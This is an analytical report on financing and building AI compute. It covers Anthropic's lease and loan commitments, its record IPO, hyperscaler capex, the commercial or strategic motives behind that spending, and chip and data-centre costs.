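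Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper as Anthropic builds a record of paying on time. A side agreement weakens that argument, because lenders could receive on-time rent paid with money borrowed from Broadcom. Since March 2026, Anthropic has had the right to borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover eligible lease payments, at 9% interest that rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, 2026). Anthropic's IPO exhibits show that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

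The 8.5% also doesn't measure belief in advanced AI, because a lender earns the same interest whether Anthropic builds a world-changing system or only sells enough coding help to pay its rent.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's share-offering documents show how well it can meet such commitments. The table's revenue and operating results come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its compute costs come from UA.News (2026), *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and from ANI (2026), an Indian news agency. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

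| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Q2 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Q3 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic earned only $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the long-term trend is strongly upward. The third-quarter dip comes mostly from the costly short-notice capacity. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a poor measure of its ability to pay. ANI attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to a non-cash charge, which arose mainly because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares).

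Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments are the more significant figure. By 10 November they had risen from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

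Anthropic must pay for the capacity it has committed to once the supplier delivers it, and in many contracts it must pay even if it leaves the capacity idle. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on those terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A data centre that opens a year late would delay the payments, but losing customers would not stop them. An earlier, confidential prospectus put spending at $518 billion or more, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

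Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion over the next year. That is slightly less than the commitments due, even before staff costs. Amodei has said that the company plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

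### The share sale

Anthropic completed the offering in November, on better terms than it first sought. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it priced 980 million at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The banks running the sale could buy another 147 million shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stock closed its first day just over $97, 17% above the offering price, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

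Anthropic receives about $79.4 billion of the IPO proceeds and existing shareholders receive the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). All six sell it chips or computing capacity, so Anthropic will spend part of that money on their products and services.

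Anthropic has about $252 billion to draw on, including the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit it held in September. That is three and a half times its commitments for the coming year, and a little more than half of those due by the end of 2030. Revenue or new borrowing must cover the rest.

### The case that finance will soon limit growth

Shareholders have begun to punish companies for their AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, and an index of chip companies lost 27% between early October and mid-November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026). In Bank of America's November survey of 169 fund managers, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* (2026). A record 38%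 thought companies were overinvesting, and only 16% wanted them to spend more.

These managers do not set capex budgets, and analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI spending. One company can also cut its spending while the total rises, as Microsoft's trimmed guidance showed in October. The survey's question about credit risk is more relevant to borrowing. Asked where a credit crisis would most likely start, 38% of respondents named the hyperscalers' bonds and 30% named private credit (*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026).

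The rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative but kept its rating at AA−. Globes reports that S&P expects Meta to fall $71 billion short of covering its spending in 2027 and to borrow all of its 2028 shortfall. Meta disputes that assessment. According to The Business Times, SpaceX sold a $25 billion bond in June, soon after going public, and the bond lost value immediately, stunning its lenders.

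Supplier support has limits too. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the first chip deal and about $43 billion on a second, and it could lend Anthropic $42 billion more. That adds up to $114 billion of exposure to one customer, though the amounts would not all peak together. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider system, UA.News reports.

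Higher interest rates are the weakest part of the case that financing could stop the spending. Chips need replacing within a few years, so most of the rent on them repays their price rather than interest. Raising the rate on the first chip deal from 6% to 7% would add less than 3% to Anthropic's yearly payment, and a one-point rise on a ten-year data-centre loan at 7.75% would add under 5% to its payments. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026) also reports that worries about a disorderly rise in bond yields had receded by November. A lender refusing to lend would do far more damage than a higher rate.

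### The case that it will not

Lenders kept lending while technology shares fell. Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale drew orders of about $115 billion, Globes reports. On 26 October Broadcom announced the second chip deal for Anthropic, in which three banks and Blackstone will lend $63 billion. UA.News reports that Broadcom's maximum liability is about 68% of the debt, compared with 84% in the first deal, so these terms protect the lenders less. If the lenders were losing confidence in Anthropic, they would have asked for more protection, though they may have asked for a higher interest rate instead. UA.News does not report the rate.

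The other half of the argument is that revenue is growing. Cloud sales rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google in a year, and Amazon's chief executive projects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft also has $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver. But part of this demand comes from the labs. Anthropic has promised three cloud companies $276 billion, which is good evidence of demand only if Anthropic can pay.

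Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term. Its best evidence is that investors lent against Anthropic's future rent payments before most of the company's revenue existed. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. The chips alone could cost $34.5 billion a gigawatt, or $690 billion for 20 gigawatts, which is twenty times the Anthropic deal.

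If outside money dried up, building would slow but not stop. Capex could rise with operating cash flow, at about 23% a year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, new capacity would then grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold at the recent pace of spending. If a lab defaulted, the racks it used would pass to someone else, and the main effect would be to make lenders reluctant to pay for more.

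### Figures that would decide it

- **Capex plans for 2027.** Growth of 20% to 30% would suggest that the hyperscalers are living within their cash flow. Growth near 70% would mean that outside money is still plentiful.
- **Anthropic's revenue growth.** To pay $70.7 billion over the coming year and still earn $1.71 per compute dollar, Anthropic needs about $121 billion of revenue. That takes growth of roughly 25% a quarter, about half its third-quarter pace.
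- **The next unsupported tranche.** Lenders would be growing warier if it made up less than 13% of a comparable deal, or cost well over 8.5% with Treasury yields unchanged.
- **Credit ratings.** The three main agencies had not published a rating for Anthropic when it filed. An investment-grade one would let it borrow from insurers and pension funds without Broadcom's promise, while a downgrade of Meta would make borrowing dearer for one of the largest builders.

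## Whether companies spend for strategic or ordinary commercial reasons

Lenders can ignore why a company buys chips, but the reason matters for judging whether treating AI as strategic brings it sooner, because companies would have done much of the spending anyway for ordinary commercial reasons.

There are three competing explanations for why companies spend so much on AI. The commercial explanation is that they build what they expect to sell, so their spending follows signed orders and expected returns, and falls when capital becomes more expensive. The defensive explanation is that they build to protect an existing business. Google, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly could take some of that away. A company in that position may accept a poor return on new chips to keep a good return elsewhere.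 The strategic explanation is that companies spend beyond any return they can foresee because they think coming second to advanced AI would be worse for them than overspending.

| Conduct | If the motive is commercial | If it is defensive | If it is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building relative to orders | Keeps pace with them | Runs ahead when a rival threatens the main business | Runs ahead regardless |
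| Response to dearer capital | Cuts back | Cuts whatever does not protect the main business | Spends for as long as anyone will fund it |
| Compute for research | Enough to keep products selling | Enough to match rivals | As much as the company can afford |
| Compute it could rent out | Goes to whoever pays | Goes to anyone but the rival it fears | Stays in-house |

### Why overbuilding proves little

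A company that deliberately builds too much may look as if it is in a race. But inventory planners have a standard formula, the newsvendor rule, under which overbuilding is often ordinary good business. The name comes from a newspaper seller who must order papers before knowing how many will sell. Let S be the loss on each unit of capacity the company turns out to lack, and E the loss on each unit it turns out not to need. The company should keep building until the chance that its capacity covers demand equals

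S ÷ (S + E)

Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 and brings in $2 if customers want it. A company without the unit then loses $1 of profit. If the owner can recover half the cost of an unneeded unit by using it later, E is $0.50. The amounts for defence and strategy below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Motive | What a missing unit costs (S) | Build until the chance of covering demand is |
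|---|---|---|
| Commercial | $1 of lost profit | 67% |
| Defensive | the same, plus $1 lost in the existing business | 80% |
| Strategic | the commercial loss, plus $3.50 for coming second | 90% |

Even the purely commercial company plans to have spare capacity two times out of three. Strategic and commercial motives both lead companies to build more by making a shortage of capacity more damaging. Outsiders see only the resulting construction, which doesn't show them which motive is behind it.

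### What executives have said

The best-known statement on the subject fits this formula closely. On Alphabet's earnings call of 23 July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an analyst that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He added that any surplus infrastructure would be widely useful to Google, which is a commercial argument that E is low. He also said that failing to stay at the frontier had significant downsides, but didn't say whether he meant lost cloud sales, weaker search or something larger.

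Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. His example was a company that planned for superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, in five years when it was possible in three. The loss in that example depends on when superintelligence arrives, and no customer has ordered it. That is about as close to the strategic explanation as a hyperscaler's chief executive has come in public. But the loss he described was being badly placed for a technology that creates new products, and he did not claim that a rival would dominate permanently.

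Zuckerberg's later statements mix strategic and commercial motives. In an essay of 10 August 2026 he called for the United States to compete against China and for superintelligence to be available to everyone, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). That article, an AFP report, noted that the flexible American rules he favours for open models would help Meta against its rivals. On 12 October he committed Meta to further vast spending to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). He made the commitment while launching Muse Wonder, a closed model whose best versions Meta will sell to businesses.

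Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August 2026, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He still describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, as the lab's guiding ambition. But he doesn't set Alphabet's capital budget, and a research chief would say much the same under any of the three explanations.

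The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two standalone labs, sound commercial when they discuss spending. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on CNBC on 11 December 2025 that he was confident revenue growth would meet the investments in computing power, and that revenue could not grow without them. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) also reports that OpenAI had issued an internal "red alert" about Google pulling ahead, which looks more defensive. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Fortune for a December 2025 cover story that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue is black on an income statement and a data centre is red. Fortune (2026) reprinted the remark when Anthropic filed to go public.

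OpenAI has since rejected outright the idea of a single winner. Its *People must remain in control of the future* backs a market in which many companies can succeed. But it also describes AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, so OpenAI does not claim that its motives are purely commercial. A company can also hope for many winners while fearing that a rival will be the only winner.

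None of this is strong evidence, because executives have reason to stress revenue to investors, and the historic stakes to governments and to researchers they hope to hire.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus deserves more weight than an interview, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. But it may overstate the risks, because lawyers list everything that might go wrong. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

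Anthropic gives a commercial reason for needing the most capable models. New releases bring in usage and revenue, so it must keep up a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' reading of a draft. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that depends this much on recent models has to keep releasing new ones, whatever it believes about the long-run future.

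The strategic reason to spend comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, which thezvi read as the core business plan. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's research arm has described a scenario in which models can fully improve themselves and the pace of progress depends almost entirely on available compute. If that happened, a lab with twice its rival's compute would improve its models much faster, and capacity bought beforehand would be worth far more than its rent. That prospect would be a reason to buy more capacity than customers have asked for.

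Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but the company treats it as a real possibility. In an amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, it told investors that, based on the models it expects to have, it could imminently reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress caused by AI. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides better evidence. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, its researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as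 fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The belief that AI will speed up AI development has some outside support, and Anthropic has put it in a legal document. But Anthropic doesn't claim that a lead would last, and warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, and notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to less cautious competitors. A company can fear falling behind in this way without expecting any company to win permanently.

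### Orders and unmet demand

The hyperscalers seem to be spending mostly for commercial reasons. Microsoft's $677 billion of contracted business and the 39% to 103% growth in cloud sales are what one would expect if companies were building for customers. In January 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that spending would shift back towards short-lived assets, chiefly servers and chips, because these track revenue growth more closely. A year later she said they made up about two-thirds of quarterly capex. Buildings take years to finish and last for decades, so a company has to commit to them before it knows who will use them, whereas it can wait for orders before buying chips. The shift fits the commercial explanation, although part of it may only reflect the need to fill finished buildings.

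The backlog depends partly on AI labs, whose own motives may be strategic. Hood said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted business at the time. A cloud company that fills a lab's order is acting commercially. But if the lab placed the order because it feared losing a race, the cloud company's capital spending is indirectly strategic, and studying the cloud company alone would not reveal that motive.

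The labs' own buying is therefore more informative. The number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic bought its current capacity 12 to 18 months ago, according to Tom's Hardware, and it bought too little to meet that demand. Amodei's policy of planning for a case near the 10th percentile of the company's forecasts helps explain the shortfall. Under the newsvendor rule, a company that bought only enough for 10th-percentile demand would be treating an unneeded unit as nine times as costly as a missing one. That is reasonable for a young company that could go bankrupt, and it is nearly the opposite of strategic overspending.

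Anthropic's buying then sped up. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose 4.8-fold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion in June 2026. Its annualised revenue rose about fivefold over the same period, from $9 billion to $46 billion, so commitments grew in step with sales until June. Between June and the October filing, Anthropic signed about $245 billion more, which would nearly double the total, while third-quarter revenue was up by a little under half. The new figure includes leases and the old one doesn't, so the comparison overstates the increase, but Anthropic's commitments were still growing faster than its sales.

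Anthropic can also end one of the largest contracts, its SpaceXAI deal worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. A buyer unsure of demand would want that option. Anthropic's own customers can leave even more easily. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of first-half revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. Anthropic has bought capacity far ahead of its customers' signed orders, but judged by expected sales, it has often bought too late.

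### Research compute as a sign of motive

When compute is short, labs have to divide it between research and customers, so the split might show their priorities. The table compares R&D compute with revenue. The figures for the two Chinese labs and for Anthropic's full year come from Epoch AI. The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware and include Anthropic's own use of Claude in R&D.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Revenue | R&D compute per $1 of revenue |
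|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $27 million | $6.78 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $53 million | $2.68 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | $1.16 billion | $1.03 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.91 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | $16.29 billion | $0.36 |

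Young companies in many industries spend several times their revenue on research before they have much to sell, so the change in how Anthropic divides its compute is more telling. Its R&D compute rose almost fivefold in a year, while its compute for serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, even though customers were waiting for capacity. The share used for serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%.

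Anthropic gave up a lot of money by doing this. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.84 of revenue. At that rate, moving a tenth of its R&D compute to customers would have added roughly $4 billion, enough to turn its operating loss of about $0.7 billion into a comfortable profit. The real gain would have been smaller, since Anthropic might have had to cut prices to sell that much more, but it is hard to dispute that it would have earned more.

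Turning customers away to protect research is the best evidence of strategic motive in any lab's conduct, but it isn't proof. If most revenue comes from models under six months old, today's research produces next year's sales, and a purely commercial lab would also turn some customers away to protect it. Falling prices also give labs a commercial reason to keep investing in research. Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak show the price of AI text processing falling 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents, so a lab that stopped improving its models would soon be selling a cheap commodity.

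A lab spending for commercial reasons would concentrate on models it could release within a year or so, while one spending for strategic reasons would put a growing share of its spending into systems that speed up its own research, even if it never meant to sell them. Anthropic does not publish how its spending divides between training, research and internal use, so outsiders cannot check which pattern it fits.

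### Who gets the chips

The five leading labs probably had only 38% to 50% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If hyperscalers believed that being first to advanced AI decided everything, one would expect their own labs to have most of their chips. If all five labs put two-thirds of their compute into R&D, as Anthropic did in early 2026, frontier R&D used about 25% to 33% of the world total. This is a rough upper limit on the share of chips used directly in trying to be first, though it leaves out data centres that companies are building ahead of demand.

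Companies also sell compute to the labs they compete with. Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $114.5 billion of computing between April 2026 and July 2033, even though Google DeepMind calls the frontier priority zero. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, but they also own stakes in it and resell its models, so they make money if either their own models or Anthropic's win. This makes sense as an investment but would be an odd choice for a company that expects only one survivor.

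xAI's deal with Anthropic is even harder to square with a winner-takes-all belief. It rented out about 300,000 of the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents that its two Memphis data centres held at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, plus part of the newer site. A company convinced that second place was ruinous would hardly do that unless it needed the cash, thought it had already fallen too far behind, or expected to replace the capacity soon. The last is quite possible, since xAI was also aiming to expand the newer site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

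If any hyperscaler is spending for strategic reasons, it is most likely Meta. In late 2025 Meta began to prioritize frontier AI, promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave to add to the chips it owned. Its cloud business is not on the scale of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, so it cannot justify building with years of customers' orders.

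Another likely motive is to protect the business against rivals. Meta and Microsoft became huge customers of Anthropic's programming tool and have since pushed their staff towards in-house alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Replacing a rival's product with your own is ordinary business, but here it requires a near-frontier model. In The Independent's *Meta warns its AI is showing signs of self-improving*, Mike Proulx, a research director at the market-research firm Forrester, compared the contest to earlier races over the PC, the web browser, search and the smartphone. Coming late to those markets was expensive, so companies can have a commercial reason to spend early even if they don't expect superintelligence.

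### Falling share prices

A company spending for commercial reasons should spend less when investors demand a higher return. This is not easy to test, because shareholders have not consistently punished AI spending. Meta's shares jumped by a double-digit percentage after its July 2025 results, and rose almost 10% between early September and mid-October 2026 as its Muse assistant topped the app charts. But shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing and depend heavily on outside money, fell more than 30% in October 2026, NDTV Profit reports.

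The hyperscalers have not yet shown how they will respond. Alphabet gave its October guidance before its record share-price fall, so the guidance was not a response to the fall. Microsoft's trim was due to late suppliers. The earlier cuts to share buybacks show that managers put the build-out ahead of what shareholders wanted in the short term, but managers who expected high returns from new data centres would do the same.

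A company's motives are harder to judge when its founders control it. Anthropic says its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Either company could keep spending through a slump out of conviction, and outsiders could not tell that from stubbornness. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their 2027 budgets will be better evidence. If they cut spending while their order backlogs are still growing, the cost of capital is limiting investment, as the commercial explanation predicts. If they raise spending sharply while their shares are falling and their orders have stalled, that would be strong evidence against the commercial explanation.

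### The $25 trillion argument

A quite different line of reasoning starts from how little companies spend. Epoch AI built an economic model called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which links investment to output in four steps:

1. Investment buys compute, and better methods make each unit of it go further.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do.
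3. Automating those tasks raises economic output.
4. The model picks the path of investment that gives the best result over time, weighing what people consume now against the larger output they could have later.

Epoch AI reports that if full automation is within reach, the best investment today is about $25 trillion. Wages make up roughly half of the world's output, or about $50 trillion a year, so getting machines that could do all that work even one year sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

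The hyperscalers' capex in 2026 is around $0.8 trillion, about 3% of that sum. One could infer that companies do not believe full automation is near, since otherwise they would spend far more. Economists call this revealed belief, the idea that people's spending is a more reliable guide to what they think than their speeches are. If the inference holds, it undermines the strategic explanation, because companies that talk about superintelligence are not spending as if they expect it soon.

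Doubt could explain part of the gap, but the 3% is not a probability, and investors can spend little while believing strongly in the prize. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre took nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor sees a 10% chance that a system that size would bring in $50 trillion, and otherwise nothing. Buying it all at once would lose $5 trillion on average, since the expected payoff is $5 trillion and the cost is $10 trillion. Now suppose a $100 billion system would show whether the idea works. The investor can buy that first and spend the other $9.9 trillion only if the test succeeds. The expected gain is then about $3.9 trillion, and only 1% of the full sum is spent in the first year.

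Epoch AI expects investors to scale up spending in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns before each new one. When Sam Altman proposed a larger jump in early 2024, trying to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

GATE includes benefits to the whole economy, while a company gains only what it can charge for. With rivals a few months behind and prices collapsing, customers might get most of the value of automation. A company that fully expected automation would then still rationally invest far less than $25 trillion. The strategic explanation is partly a claim that the winner would escape this competition, so low spending does count against the version in which one company is sure of capturing nearly everything.

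Physical limits also help explain why companies spend far less than the predicted $25 trillion. That sum is about a quarter of the world's yearly output, close to what the world now invests in everything, including houses and roads. Nobody could turn that much money into chips at once, since a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to plan and build. In the article reporting the figure, Epoch AI calls the prediction dubious and notes that GATE does not model such delays very explicitly. It also stresses how uncertain the returns are when a mistake costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending of $0.8 trillion is therefore compatible with companies doubting full automation, but also with their expecting it within a decade and building about as fast as they dare.

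## How money becomes working compute

Turning AI capital spending into running chips takes chip factories, server makers, builders and electricity suppliers, and each can expand only so fast. Extra money shortens the wait at some points, but at others it mainly raises the price of whatever is scarce.

### From silicon to a working server

An AI chip combines three main components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Logic dies are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that feeds the logic dies data at high speed. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic and also does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the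 memory.

| Stage | Typical timing |
|---|---|
| TSMC makes the logic dies | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Memory makers supply HBM | at least 8 weeks before it ships |
| TSMC packages the chip | about 8 weeks before it ships |
| The buyer installs the server | a few weeks to six months after the sale |
| Builders finish a gigawatt site | about two years from the start |

An order can become working compute in well under a year if the factories have spare capacity and a powered building is ready. If the building doesn't exist yet, the process takes two years or more. The production times come from Epoch AI, and the two-year building time comes from its *Trends in AI* (2026).

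Most of what buyers pay for AI chips doesn't go to these factories. The four big American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $52 billion on components in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, based on the sum of Epoch's quarterly figures. So roughly a quarter of that spending paid for components, and much of the rest was the designers' profit margin, chiefly Nvidia's. At the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of component spending, packaging 15%, logic 13%, and other parts 10%.

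### What $200 billion buys

The $38 billion gigawatt site is a hypothetical American data centre, full of Nvidia's GB200 servers and drawing all its power from the grid. Epoch AI estimates that owning it costs $8.5 billion a year. About $0.9 billion of that is running costs, and the rest spreads the up-front cost over the life of the equipment, with a return for investors. Epoch AI charges 24% of the purchase price a year for servers and networking, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. If x is the up-front cost of servers and networking in billions of dollars, then

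0.24x + 0.13(38 − x) + 0.9 = 8.5

and x is about 24. Servers alone make up 60% of the yearly cost, which puts their purchase price at about $21 billion. The split below follows from those rounded figures, so it is approximate.

| Part of the site | Up-front cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
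| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, land | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Running costs | – | $0.9 billion |

Other estimates of the up-front cost differ. S&P Global (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion a gigawatt as of September 2025. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's chip and building loans come to about $45 billion a gigawatt, if the chip deal covers only one gigawatt. The table applies each figure to $200 billion, a little less than the four biggest spenders' total for the third quarter of 2026.

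| Basis | Cost per gigawatt | What $200 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global's estimate | $25–30 billion | 6.7–8.0 gigawatts |
| New Carlisle | about $32 billion | 6.3 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI's model | $38 billion | 5.3 gigawatts |
| Anthropic's loans | about $45 billion | 4.4 gigawatts |

The choice of chip affects how much compute the money buys more than the choice of cost estimate does. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, holds about 700,000 H100-equivalents, at $50,000 each. At that price, $200 billion buys 4 million. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, holds 1.5 million. Today's largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, and if a site like that costs $38 billion, $200 billion buys nearly 8 million H100-equivalents. Sellers had delivered about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025.

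The yearly cost also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's estimate rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### More money or better chips

Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in operations per dollar. Capex is growing 1.7-fold a year and chips are becoming 30% more cost-effective, which gives a product of 2.2. This is less than the measured 2.5-fold growth in chip sales.

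The 30% figure is probably out of date. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) came out in October 2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached buyers in volume. Epoch AI has since measured what buyers actually got for their money, and found that performance per dollar has risen 49% each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which closes the gap.

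The match is less precise than it looks because capex includes buildings and ordinary servers, while the 49% covers only chips and is adjusted for inflation (45% without the adjustment). Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. Looking at chip purchases alone avoids the mismatch with capex and shows that the two sources of growth alternated.

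| Year | World spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |

In 2024 companies got more compute mostly by spending more. In 2025 better chips contributed more than extra money did, as Blackwell chips came to make up most purchases. Performance per dollar had risen only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so compute can grow slowly in a year between chip generations even if capex keeps climbing. This is a reason for caution when estimating next year's compute from next year's budgets.

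### Where extra money buys speed

More money can speed up construction. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to get the capacity through Oracle's cloud, then decided to buy the chips itself to go faster.

In the gigawatt model, servers and networking cost about $5.8 billion a year whether or not they are running, so waiting six months for a grid connection wastes about $2.9 billion. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year under Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, chips running at 71% of full power, and another 14% for cooling and other equipment. The owner could pay twice the grid price for nearly five years before the extra cost reached $2.9 billion.

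On-site gas turbines let an owner start running a data center before the grid connection is ready. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on the brokerage Bernstein's estimates, puts generators and turbines at only about 6% of a site's cost, or a little over $2 billion on a $38 billion site. Epoch AI leaves on-site generation out of its model and says that including it would probably raise the site's cost.

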